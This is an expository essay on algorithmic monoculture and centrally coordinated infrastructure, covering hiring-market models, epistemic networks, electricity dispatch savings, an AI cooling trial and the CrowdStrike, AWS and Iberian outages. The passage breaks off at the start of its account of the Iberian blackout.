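Suppose a certain kind of ice storm occurs on one day in a thousand, and ten utilities train their models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen days. There is a 37% chance that none of those days had such a storm, in which case all ten models may fail when one arrives. If each utility had used its own random sample of 1,000 days, the chance that all ten samples lacked a storm would be about 1 in 22,000. Training a single model on the ten samples combined gives the same odds. For this kind of gap, the variety of the data matters more than the number of models, so a central AI with access to everyone's records would have no disadvantage.

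Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors caused by randomness in training. Training several models on the same data can help with the random errors, because a different random start may give the right answer, but it can't add information about a storm that nobody recorded.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

A shared system can also do harm when nothing has failed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model of hiring. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own recruiter or from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list.

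A small case of their model shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. Each recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In both cases a list becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

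| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's road network, where a new shortcut slows everyone down.

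The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. A separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently. In this example, the best candidate is left without a job 11.6% of the time with two recruiters and 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for recruiters of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent lists disagree about who is best, the top name on each must still be better on average than the name below it. Second, a firm that hires second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate list, since that leaves better people to choose from. Neither condition always holds. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a list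 makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same list as its rival than using an equally accurate list of its own.

The losses in their examples are also small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, total value can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone is better off sharing it. The result shows that a more accurate system doesn't always improve the total, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss. Small losses could still last a long time, because nobody would notice them.

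Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing their own sources of advice lose at most half the value they could have had under the best possible choice of sources, however many firms and sources there are. This holds if the advice is "stochastically consistent", meaning roughly that any two candidates are at least as likely to be ranked in the correct order as in the reverse, wherever the other candidates are ranked.

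Biased advice weakens the guarantee. If the correct order may be only (1 − δ) times as likely as the reverse, the best possible total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times what the firms get. This factor is 2 when δ is 0 and 5 when δ is 0.5. With no limit on the bias, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always identifies one star candidate but ranks worthless candidates just behind. One firm gets the star and the others hire the worthless candidates, yet using the algorithm is still each firm's best choice. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows that a system that reliably identifies the best candidate may still rank the others badly.

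The guarantee also depends on firms being free to drop the shared algorithm. A firm will do so if its own recruiter would serve it better, which limits how bad the outcome can be. A government that required every hospital to follow the same system would remove that limit.

### Does the defence of monoculture apply to infrastructure?

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections to monoculture, mostly in hiring.

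Critics fear that a person whom a shared algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A person rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at one firm moves to the top of the next firm's list. A shared algorithm could shut out a whole social group if it ranked all the group's members last, but separate algorithms can also shut out a group that none of them ranked last, if each firm happens to prefer someone else.

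Hedden and Raghavan also reject the objection that monoculture deprives people of control over their prospects. A single test is easier to game, but applying to many firms with different tests favours people with the time and money to do so. With effects in both directions, Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to prefer a polyculture.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In one simulation, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of how good each one was. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy. But an "ensemble", a single system that averaged all the separate estimates and gave every firm the result, did slightly better than the separate firms, because it used all the information for every decision while each of them used only its own part. One system can therefore match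 or beat a polyculture if it includes the same diversity. They doubt that this is always practical, because somebody would have to pay for all the separate data and models.

Some infrastructure decisions resemble hiring. If a country has 20 spare transformers and 25 damaged substations, five substations will go without, no matter how many algorithms allocate the transformers. The reply about exclusion applies in such cases, and an ensemble could well make the best use of what everyone knows.

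Most safety decisions differ from hiring, where a candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the next. Suppose fifty water companies ask whether a certain pump seal will last another winter. If one company keeps a bad seal, the other forty-nine can still keep theirs, so the number of failures is not fixed in advance, and a shared error can raise it from one to fifty. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their reasoning depends on firms being unable to hire the same candidate. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can give its prize to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

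They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates the shared algorithm missed. Competition is much less likely to help in infrastructure, where two companies seldom compete to supply water to the same street. A regulator or public auditor would have to look for what the shared system missed.

An ensemble doesn't solve the problem of joint loss either. It makes errors smaller, but everyone who uses it makes the same ones. If ten regions rely on separate forecasts, some will hold too much power in reserve and others too little, so they can help one another. If all ten rely on the ensemble, they will usually be closer to the right amount, but when it underestimates the reserve needed, they will all be short at once. Averaging can cancel out the separate models' mistakes, but not a fault in the software that combines them. Hedden and Raghavan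 begin with the analogy of a crop failure, but their simulations measure the quality of hiring and learning and do not model a simultaneous breakdown.

### Learning from different attempts

A system that always chooses what looks best may stop collecting evidence about the alternatives. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They model the problem as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. If the machine with better odds has a run of bad luck early, a player who always picks the machine with the better record may never try the first one again.

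In a monoculture everyone sees the same record, so if they abandon the better machine, they all do so together. In a polyculture, each group keeps its own record, and someone who later compared the records would choose the wrong machine only if every group had got stuck on it. If the starting evidence gives each group a 10% chance of getting stuck, the chance that three groups all do is 0.1%. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a polyculture is less likely than a monoculture to misidentify the better machine.

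One system can avoid the trap if its designers make it experiment. A common method gives a bonus to options with little data, so the system keeps trying them occasionally. Separate users may object, since nobody wants to get an inferior option so that others can learn. Zollman describes exploration as a public good because whoever tries something new bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit, so individuals tend to do too little of it. A central controller has an advantage over a shared adviser because it can assign one district to test a new method and spread the burden fairly over time. But experiments on a power grid can cause blackouts, and a cautious operator might stop the experiments.

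Sharing too much can be a problem even among people who are all trying to find the truth. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The new treatment is in fact better, but when the two optimists test it, both happen to get results that count slightly against it. Once all four have shared these results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so they never learn that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other optimist's result, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and carried on testing.

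In simulations of larger groups, Zollman compared networks where each researcher sees only two neighbours, where one researcher is also visible to everyone, and where everyone sees everything. Groups in the sparsest networks found the truth most often but took the longest. Fully connected groups were the fastest and least reliable, and those with a hub came in between. Across all possible networks of six people, the density of connections mattered more than whether anyone was at the centre. This suggests that the danger for infrastructure comes from every operator reacting to the same evidence at once, which could also happen through a shared database without any AI.

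The effect is easy to exaggerate. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, so they were very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with larger differences. The sparse network's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it had almost vanished at 53%. It also shrank when each researcher collected more data. They concluded that reducing communication is poor advice in general, because it always slows learning and rarely makes it more reliable.

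They did find that groups robustly benefit from keeping different views alive for a while. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. An operator forecasting tomorrow's demand gets fresh evidence every day, so withholding any of it has little benefit. Rare faults are closer to the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears, because evidence is scarce and the better of two methods may be only slightly better.

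### Diversity against ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each person has their own method of improving a solution and gets stuck in certain places. When one person gets stuck, another takes over. Hong and Page assumed that nobody can always find the best solution alone, that somebody can improve any solution short of the best, and that one method is better on average than all the others. They then compared the top performers in a very large population with a group of the same size picked at random from it.

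In a large enough population, the top performers will all use the single best method, so a group of them gets stuck where any one of them would. A large random group does better because it will almost certainly include somebody who can get past each obstacle.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this conclusion mostly restates its assumptions. The random group is assumed to contain every method it needs, so it cannot get stuck, while the experts are assumed to be clones of one another, who can all get stuck together. Thompson is right that this proves very little about human teams. The ten best engineers in a country are not clones, and a team picked at random from the public would not outperform them.

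Copies of a single AI model, however, are close to clones. A government that ran a hundred copies of the best available model would gain little over running one, apart from speed and some random variation. So Hong and Page's argument supports adding a different model that can solve something the best one can't, but not replacing the best model with a collection of weaker ones. Zollman reaches a similar view in a review of this field, concluding that diversity helps when a problem has many solutions that look good until someone finds a very different, better one, and matters little when steady improvement leads to the best answer.

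### When everyone gets the same forecast

Sometimes a shared forecast is wrong because people believe it. *The El Farol Bar Problem*, by the economist Brian Arthur, is based on a bar in Santa Fe that played Irish music on Thursdays. In it, people go if they expect few others and stay at home if they expect a crowd. In the usual version there are 100 people, and the bar is enjoyable if no more than 60 come.

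Suppose all 100 people consult the same app. If it predicts 40 visitors, everyone goes, and if it predicts 80, nobody does. No prediction can be right, however intelligent the app is. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Nobody goes there anymore, it's too crowded* (2004) quotes Bruce Edmonds's general point that any model most people share will defeat itself.

People who predict in different ways can do much better. Arthur, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), considers a case where 70% of their predictions stay above 60 for a long time. Only about 30 people would come, which would discredit the high predictions and support those near 30. More people would then go, so the mix of predictions tends to correct itself. The result may still be unfair. *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* models people who repeat whatever has worked for them, and they eventually split into those who always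 go and those who almost never do.

A central controller can pick 60 people each week and rotate the list, so that everyone goes three weeks in five. An adviser could do the same by telling 60 people to go and 40 to stay at home. If the others follow this advice, nobody gains by ignoring it, because a 61st visitor would find the bar too crowded. Coordination is easier here than in Pigou's road example, where drivers on the slow road would gain by switching. Crowding happens because everyone gets the same advice, which an adviser will tend to give if it treats each user's question separately.

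The same thing could happen on a power grid. Suppose an AI tells the owners of 100,000 electric cars that electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m., and each car draws 7 kilowatts. If they all follow the advice, demand will jump by 700 megawatts at 2 a.m., and electricity may no longer be cheap. If each car needs an hour's charge, a controller could spread the charging over six hours and keep the extra demand below 120 megawatts, but it has to know how much the local cables can carry. If its figure is too high, it will overload them every night until somebody corrects it, whereas drivers who each guessed for themselves would not all make the same mistake.

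## Measured gains from centrally coordinated infrastructure

The best evidence of savings from central coordination comes from electricity. Grid operators in much of the United States use software to decide, every few minutes, how much each power plant should produce. Many regions switched to this method overnight, so economists can compare costs before and after. There is less evidence on AI control, and most of it comes from the companies that built the systems.

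### How a grid operator decides which plants run

ISO New England runs the grid and the wholesale electricity markets in six American states. According to its *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026), plant owners, importers and some large customers submit offers stating how much electricity they can supply, or how much less they could use, and the lowest price they would accept. Software, rather than staff, then looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand and keeps the grid safe.

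A longer guide, ISO New England's *An Overview of New England's Wholesale Electricity Markets*, describes the process. Plant owners submit offers for the next day by 10:30 a.m. and state what it costs to start each plant and the least and most it can produce. The operator adds a model of the network, a list of out-of-service lines and the spare capacity it needs. The software then selects which plants should be on in each hour, a step called unit commitment. A plant with cheap fuel may stay off if starting it would cost more than it would save. The software also checks that the grid would survive the sudden loss of a power line or generator.

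The next step, economic dispatch, sets how much each running plant should produce. If plant i offers power at cᵢ per megawatt-hour and produces qᵢ megawatt-hours, the software minimises the sum of cᵢqᵢ over all plants. Total output must match demand, each plant must stay within its limits, and no line may carry more than its capacity.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts. Plants A and B are outside the city, and plant C is inside it. Each can produce up to 60 megawatts.

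| Plant | Offer per megawatt-hour | Output if the line into the city has no limit | Output if the line carries at most 80 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (outside) | $20 | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| B (outside) | $40 | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| C (inside) | $90 | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| Total cost per hour | | $2,800 | $3,800 |

The same calculation produces the price at each place, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If the line has no limit, the extra electricity comes from B, so the price is $40 everywhere, and A receives $40 even though it offered to sell at $20. If the line is full, an extra megawatt-hour in the city has to come from C, so the price is $90 in the city and $40 outside it. One more megawatt of line capacity would then save $50 an hour, the difference between the two prices. New England's operator calculates such prices, which are in effect Lange's shadow prices, for more than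 a thousand places.

The operator repeats the dispatch throughout the day, because demand, weather and breakdowns never match the forecast exactly. Each time, it tells plants how much they should be producing 10 to 15 minutes later. Operators still review the software's recommendations before starting extra plants at short notice.

Paying every plant the same price gives owners a reason to be fairly honest. If A's owner asked for $35 instead of $20, it would still receive $40, and if it asked for too much, A might not run. But B's owner could ask for $89 and still sell, because the only alternative is C at $90. ISO New England acknowledges that suppliers can sometimes push prices up in this way, since few people check the price before using electricity. It therefore screens offers for signs of this under its market rules.

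### Fifteen overnight switches

*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) provides the most thorough measurement of the savings. In 1999, the American grid consisted of 98 areas, each with a single authority that decided which plants should run. Most of these authorities were local monopolies that owned the plants and the lines. Their engineers estimated what each plant cost to run, and the monopolies arranged any trade with neighbours through separate contracts. By 2012, 60 of the 98 areas had handed these decisions to independent operators that ran auctions, in 15 separate overnight switches.

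Cicala compared cost changes in areas that switched with those over the same period in areas that did not. If costs fell by 6% in the first group and 2% in the second, for example, the estimated effect would be about 4%. Because areas switched at different times, a single event such as a fall in gas prices is unlikely to explain the result. He also adjusted for demand, fuel prices and the season, using hourly records for nearly every power plant in the country.

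Market dispatch cut production costs by about 5%, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Cicala included the cost of generating imported electricity elsewhere in this estimate. Otherwise, an area that imports more electricity would appear to save the whole cost of the plants it turns off, and he would have found a saving of 8%.

He therefore measured two things in each area. "Out of merit" costs are the extra costs of running an expensive plant while a cheaper one in the same area stands idle. These fell by 16%. Gains from trade are the savings from replacing one area's electricity with cheaper electricity from another. These rose by 55%, on a 25% increase in the amount traded. The increase in trade looks more impressive as a percentage, but it started from a much smaller base, so most of the money came from the fall in out-of-merit costs:

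| Yearly saving | At 1999 levels | At 2012 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower out-of-merit costs | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Higher gains from trade | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

These figures do not cleanly separate the effects of trading more and running local plants better. In Cicala's example, a plant that costs $50 per megawatt-hour replaces one in another area that costs $100. Each area has a cheaper plant it could in principle have used at the margin. The exporting area's costs $30 and the importing area's costs $75. His method counts $45 of the $50 saved as a gain from trade and the other $5 as a fall in out-of-merit costs, although a single trade produced both.

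The savings were largest in the mild months, when utilities usually shut plants for maintenance. Cicala suggests that a utility used to replace the lost output with another of its own plants, even an expensive one, whereas the auction let it use cheaper power from neighbouring companies. If so, part of the saving came from removing each company's bias towards its own equipment, which would have been possible without better computing.

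New England had the largest increase in trade, while most estimates for Texas were too close to zero to show an effect. Cicala's margins of error would roughly double if each of the 98 areas counted as a single observation, but both main effects would still be clear. He found little sign that areas gained or lost when a market opened next to them.

### Trades that pairs of companies could not find

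*Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2008) explains why an electricity company that knows its own costs and can telephone its neighbours often can't find most of the profitable trades itself. Electricity spreads over every available path, and flows in opposite directions on the same line cancel out. In the paper's example, three plants, A, B and C, stand at the corners of a triangle of power lines. A can produce electricity for $5 a unit, B for $15 and C for $16. B's owner has customers for 900 units and would like to buy from A instead of generating the electricity at B.

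Two-thirds of what A sends to B goes directly, and the other third goes through C. The line between A and C can carry only 100 units, so A can sell B at most 300 units. Selling that much saves $3,000.

B could also buy 300 units from C, although C's electricity costs $1 more per unit than B's own. A third of it would travel to B by way of A, against the flow on the crowded line, which would free enough capacity for A to send 600 units. B and A would save $10 on each unit from A and lose $1 on each unit from C, for a total saving of $5,700.

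B could work this out on a triangle. A real grid has around 10,000 connection points, and finding such combinations can require knowing what everyone else is producing, information that companies keep private. Before central auctions, traders in the Midwest submitted each proposed deal to a reservation system and learned only whether it would fit on the network. Line capacity went to whoever asked first. In another of Mansur and White's examples, a trade worth $160 takes up three-quarters of a line's capacity and shrinks a later $12,000 trade to a third of its size. Like the drivers on Pigou's narrow road, the first pair of traders has no reason to consider how its trade affects others.

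In October 2004, nineteen Midwestern companies that had traded in this way joined PJM, which already ran a central auction further east. The switch took place in a single day, and the companies, their plants and the power lines stayed the same, so Mansur and White could attribute the changes that followed to the new rules with some confidence.

The flow of electricity from the Midwest to the east rose from 35 million to 105 million kilowatt-hours a day. The price gap between the two regions narrowed by 35–49% in the daytime and by 37–81% at night. Plant records show the same shift, with the six largest generating units among the new members producing 22% more at night than in the previous six months. Their output had barely changed over the same months a year earlier.

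Mansur and White estimated that the change saved $162 million to $181 million in its first year, against a one-off cost of about $40 million. Companies trading in pairs had previously captured only about 45% of the gains later achieved through the auction. The dollar figures depend on a model of what each region would have supplied, though the plant records make a large error in the direction of the effect unlikely. The saving was large relative to the cost of the change, but it was less than 1% of the roughly $22 billion traded on PJM's markets each year.

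Other estimates are similar. The consultancy Brattle (2009) found that production costs on another Midwestern grid fell by almost 4% as it moved from no organised regional market to a full one, saving about $261 million a year. For Texas, where Cicala found no clear effect, *The Efficiency and Environmental Impacts of Market Organization* (Brehm and Zhang, 2019) estimated that replacing trade between pairs of companies with a central auction saved about $59 million a year. It is therefore reasonable to expect a gain of a few per cent when a grid adopts central dispatch, though some grids will gain less.

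### A result that both sides of the planning debate can claim

Lange's supporters can point to a computer that solves the equations, sets the prices and outperforms companies that bargain with one another, but Hayek's supporters can reply that the computer has no information about the plants' costs until the owners submit their offers. An owner who knows that a boiler is running badly, or that gas will be expensive tomorrow, can reflect that in a single number and will lose money if the number is wrong.

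Cicala compared market dispatch with 98 separate planners, each in charge of its own territory, rather than with a free market. The switch replaced engineers' estimates with owners' offers, and in many places it also merged small territories into larger ones. His average can't show how much of the 5% came from each change. He told the American Economic Association that the result showed the value of integrating the utilities as well as of markets. The PJM study is more helpful on this point, because the Midwestern companies were already trading electricity with one another before a central system took over the matching.

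These savings are evidence for a fairly modest kind of central controller, one that chooses how much each plant produces but does not own the plants. It depends on offers from hundreds of people who have their own money at stake. An AI that also took over the plants would need another source for the information in those offers.

### Costs that dispatch leaves out

The software minimises the cost of the offers it receives, so it does not account for any harm that the owners do not have to pay for. *Market Dispatch and Emissions in U.S. Electricity Markets*, by Asgari, Malloy and Liu, applied Cicala's approach to pollution over the same period. Market dispatch slightly reduced the damage from carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides because it used inefficient plants less, but it moved production to cheap coal plants that emitted more sulphur dioxide. The working paper estimates that environmental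 damage rose overall by $2 billion to $11 billion a year, compared with savings of $3 billion to $5 billion.

They conclude that the damage far exceeded the savings. Their range does not quite establish that, since the true figures could be $2 billion in damage and $5 billion in savings, but it does show that the 5% saving can't be used as a measure of the benefit to society. The areas that switched later showed no significant increase in damage, so the result depends partly on the fuels available at the time. The software worked as designed, and a charge for sulphur dioxide that matched the harm would have changed its results. A central AI with a more powerful optimiser would pursue an incomplete objective more thoroughly, so mistakes in the objective would matter more.

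Savings in production also do not always show up in customers' bills, as R Street Institute's *Why wholesale market benefits are not always apparent in customer bills* (2021) points out. In the example of the three plants, the price is $40 when the line has no limit. If A could produce electricity for $10 instead of $20, the cost of supplying the city would fall by $600 an hour, but B would still set the price at $40. A's owner would keep the whole saving, at least until other companies built plants like it.

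The studies are also short-term. Cicala's main estimates cover the first two years after each switch, when the grid still relied on plants and lines built under the old system. Investors can use local differences in price to see where a new line would be worth most, so the savings could grow over time, but they could also shrink. Liu modelled how market dispatch changes a utility's incentives to build transmission lines and found that, in theory, investment could rise or fall.

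### AI that runs a cooling plant

The dispatch software in these studies uses conventional optimisation, in which people specify the objective and limits and a computer calculates the solution. Machine learning now controls some smaller systems, and data-centre cooling is the best-known case. In 2016, Google reported that machine learning had cut the energy it used to cool its data centres by up to 40%, with staff carrying out the program's recommendations. In 2018, it reported average savings of about 30% from a later version that adjusted the equipment itself. Both figures are the company's own and cover only cooling energy, not a data centre's total electricity use.

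We can learn more from a later trial in ordinary buildings, because the researchers published their method in detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university campus and at a complex containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions. Here the program learned to use as little energy as possible while keeping the buildings comfortable.

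Every five minutes the program took in 50 readings, such as temperatures and water flows, and chose 12 settings for the equipment. For each of about 100,000 possible combinations of settings, a group of neural networks predicted how much energy the plant would use and whether any reading would go outside its permitted range. The program discarded the combinations that looked likely to break a limit and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It was less likely to choose a combination when the networks' predictions differed, but it occasionally tried one of these to learn from the result. It retrained on the new data every day. Separate safety checks in the building's own control system could alter the program's instructions.

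The AI and the usual rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger in a typical building.

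Some of the saving came from coordination within the plant. The AI sometimes made the cooling towers work harder, which used more electricity but let the chillers run more efficiently and reduced the total. The AI saved less on hot days with heavy demand. Luo and colleagues think this is because most of the equipment then has to run close to full power, leaving few choices to make. A perfect traffic router, by contrast, is most useful when roads are nearly full, so findings about the value of coordination in one kind of network may not hold for another.

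The trial also showed how hard it is to turn local knowledge into rules. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every rule in advance. The team ended up with 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the conditions it had to maintain, and sometimes no action satisfied them all. People from the control company had to work with the managers to find out which rules mattered. Old records were of limited help because the rule-based controller had nearly always done the same thing in the same conditions, so the AI could not learn from them what other actions would do.

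DeepMind, Google and the controller's manufacturer, Trane, ran the trial, so it was not an independent evaluation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". The survey also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say that the two systems used similar algorithms. That disagreement is about how the data-centre system worked and has little bearing on how much energy it saved.

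### Traffic lights and control rooms

Traffic control comes closer to the popular picture of an AI that runs a city, but the evidence is weaker. Alibaba's City Brain, which began in Hangzhou in 2016, uses cameras and other data to adjust traffic lights. Alibaba reported that traffic moved about 15% faster in the trial district. Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to suggest new timings for the lights, and the city's engineers decide whether to use them. Google says this can reduce stops by up to 30% at the junctions involved.

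Both figures come from suppliers. "Up to 30%" describes the best junctions, so the average must be lower. A comparison of traffic before and after also includes the effects of weather, school holidays and roadworks. Measuring only the junctions with new timings can miss queues that may have moved to the next junction. Suppose 1,000 drivers each save 30 seconds at a retimed junction, but 600 of them then lose 40 seconds further on. Measurements at the retimed junction show a saving of 500 minutes, but the drivers save only 100 minutes in total.

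A city could run a fairer test by copying the cooling trial. It could alternate between the old and new timings each week and measure whole journeys across the district. Faster roads might attract more drivers, and a short trial would miss most of them, so the city would also need to measure again after a year or so.

The evidence for AI in grid control rooms is weaker than Cicala's. The tools described by the Texas operator ERCOT and the Electric Power Research Institute advise human operators, so any saving depends on operators following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The baseline is also harder to beat than in the cooling trial, because dispatch software already finds the cheapest output for the offers and forecasts it receives. AI would have to improve the forecasts, find better schedules for starting plants, or work quickly enough to consider options that operators now leave out.

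If a better forecast lets an operator hold 100 megawatts less in reserve, and each megawatt of reserve costs $5 an hour, the operator saves $500 an hour, or about $4.4 million a year. To test this, the operator could run the dispatch software on the same offers with the old forecast and then with the AI's, and compare what the two plans would have cost. The test would also need to count the hours when the smaller reserve would have been insufficient, because a single such hour could cost more than a year's savings.

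### From one sector to several

Electricity is unusually easy to coordinate because every megawatt-hour at a given place and time is the same, meters record it almost perfectly, and the objective is mostly financial. A 5% saving on a power grid is therefore very weak evidence of how much more could be saved by putting several sectors under one system.

That extra saving may be smaller than it looks, because sectors can already coordinate through prices. Suppose a water company moves 10 megawatt-hours of pumping from an hour when electricity costs $90 per megawatt-hour to one when it costs $40. The company saves $500 and the grid needs less from its most expensive plants, even though no single system controls both water and power. A joint controller's added benefit is only what it achieves beyond this. It might help more in an emergency, for instance by keeping a pumping station running because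 a hospital depends on it. None of these studies measured that kind of benefit.

These studies also did not measure the cost of rare failures. In Cicala's data, a blackout would appear only as a few hours of low demand and fuel use, without the losses to the homes and factories that had no power. If central dispatch saves $3 billion to $5 billion a year, one additional $100 billion failure every 20 to 33 years would cancel the saving. Cicala's results give no reason to think that market dispatch made such a failure more likely, but he measured production costs and did not test for this.

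During the cooling trial, the rule-based controller ran the plant every other day, so it stayed in working order as a backup and the staff stayed familiar with it. Letting the AI run the plant every day would roughly double the energy saved. But after ten years, the old controller might no longer suit the equipment, and the staff might discover this only when the AI failed.

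## Failures of systems that many depend on

Evidence about the risks of sharing a system has to come from failures of shared systems. Investigators and engineers have reconstructed three recent ones in detail. In July 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud computing, disrupted services around the world. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power. AI caused none of these failures, but they are relevant because a central AI would also send the same software to many sites and run services that depend on one another.

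### A faulty file on millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can see and block almost anything, but a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small data files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour, so that it can respond to new attacks without a change to the program.

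According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault had been there since February 2024. A new type of file listed 21 inputs to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and the first files all had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never tried to read the 21st input. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a real condition in that position. A checking program approved the file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

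CrowdStrike released the file all at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million Windows computers were crashing each time they restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many crashed before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them in safe mode and delete the file, often one computer at a time. Ten days later, the number of computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its earlier level. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

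This was a common-mode failure. Airlines, banks and hospitals stopped work on the same morning because they had bought the same product. Diversity of operating systems limited the damage, since computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty file was separate from them.

A central AI could fail in the same way if it met a situation that its tests had not included. CrowdStrike had run manual and automated tests, but all 12 automated test cases used the wildcard, so more tests of the same kind would not have found the fault.

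### How three safeguards erased an address

AWS divides its data centres into regions so that a failure in one should not affect the others. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, other computers lost contact with DynamoDB, a database in the Northern Virginia region that many AWS services rely on. Its address had disappeared from the domain name system, the directory computers use to find one another.

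AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a system meant to make the directory more reliable. One program wrote plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, each in a different location, put the plans into effect, so the loss of one would not matter. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was new, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's address, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with the old one. The faster copy, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted the old plan while it was in use. This left the address blank and the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

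Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. Once the database was back, the system tried to re-register all the servers, but there were so many that registrations expired before it could complete them, which added to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually got the system working again by limiting new requests and restarting some of its machines.

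A backlog of network settings then left some new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks treated the missing connections as faults and took healthy equipment out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. The three copies and the health checks were both meant to protect customers.

The failure was only partly contained within the region. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them, but some people elsewhere could not sign in because signing in depended on Northern Virginia. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS had known about this kind of dependence for a decade. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a 2015 failure of the same database that also spread to other services. CyberCube, which models such risks for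 insurers, could give only a rough estimate of the insured losses from the 2025 outage, between $38 million and $581 million.

During the failure, AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as planned. It was also designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. But the checking system kept responding with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A backup that takes over when a central AI stops responding would likewise do nothing if the AI kept giving wrong instructions.

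### Ninety seconds in Spain

The Iberian blackout was a cascade in physical equipment. The main evidence comes from a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Some were from Spain and Portugal, but experts from two unaffected countries led the panel. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the panel's conclusions, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the full 472-page report.

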